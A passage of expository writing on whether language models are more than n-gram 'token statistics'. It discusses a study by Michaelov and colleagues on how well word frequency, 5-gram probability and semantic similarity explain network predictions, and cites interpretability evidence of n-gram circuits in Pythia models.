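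The objection is therefore fair if "token statistics" means counts of particular words. A network's advantage over an n-gram model with the same context window can support the claim that the network generalizes across similar words, but not a claim about long-range structure, because a network can have a lower loss than a count model even on text generated by an n-gram model.

#### Similar predictions and different computations

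A close match between a network and an n-gram model can also be misleading. Michaelov and colleagues analyzed the log probabilities that networks assigned to words in sentences that weren't in the training data. A word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance.

The 98% fit comes from early in training, when the networks' predictions mostly followed word frequency. The fit fell as training continued, though it stayed above 50% even for the largest networks. Using 5-gram counts from a different corpus hardly changed the fit, so the fit can't show that a network has stored one particular table of counts.

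Even if a network's predictions perfectly matched those of an n-gram model, the match wouldn't show how the network computes them. A table of counts predicts "smiles" after "the farmer" because the words have often occurred together. A network that had learned agreement could give "smiles" the same probability, and we could distinguish them only by examining the network's internal computation. Michaelov and colleagues cite research that found circuits for bigram prediction in the Pythia networks and neurons that respond to particular n-grams in another family of networks. This is direct evidence that networks do some n-gram prediction internally, but it doesn't show that they make all their predictions this way.
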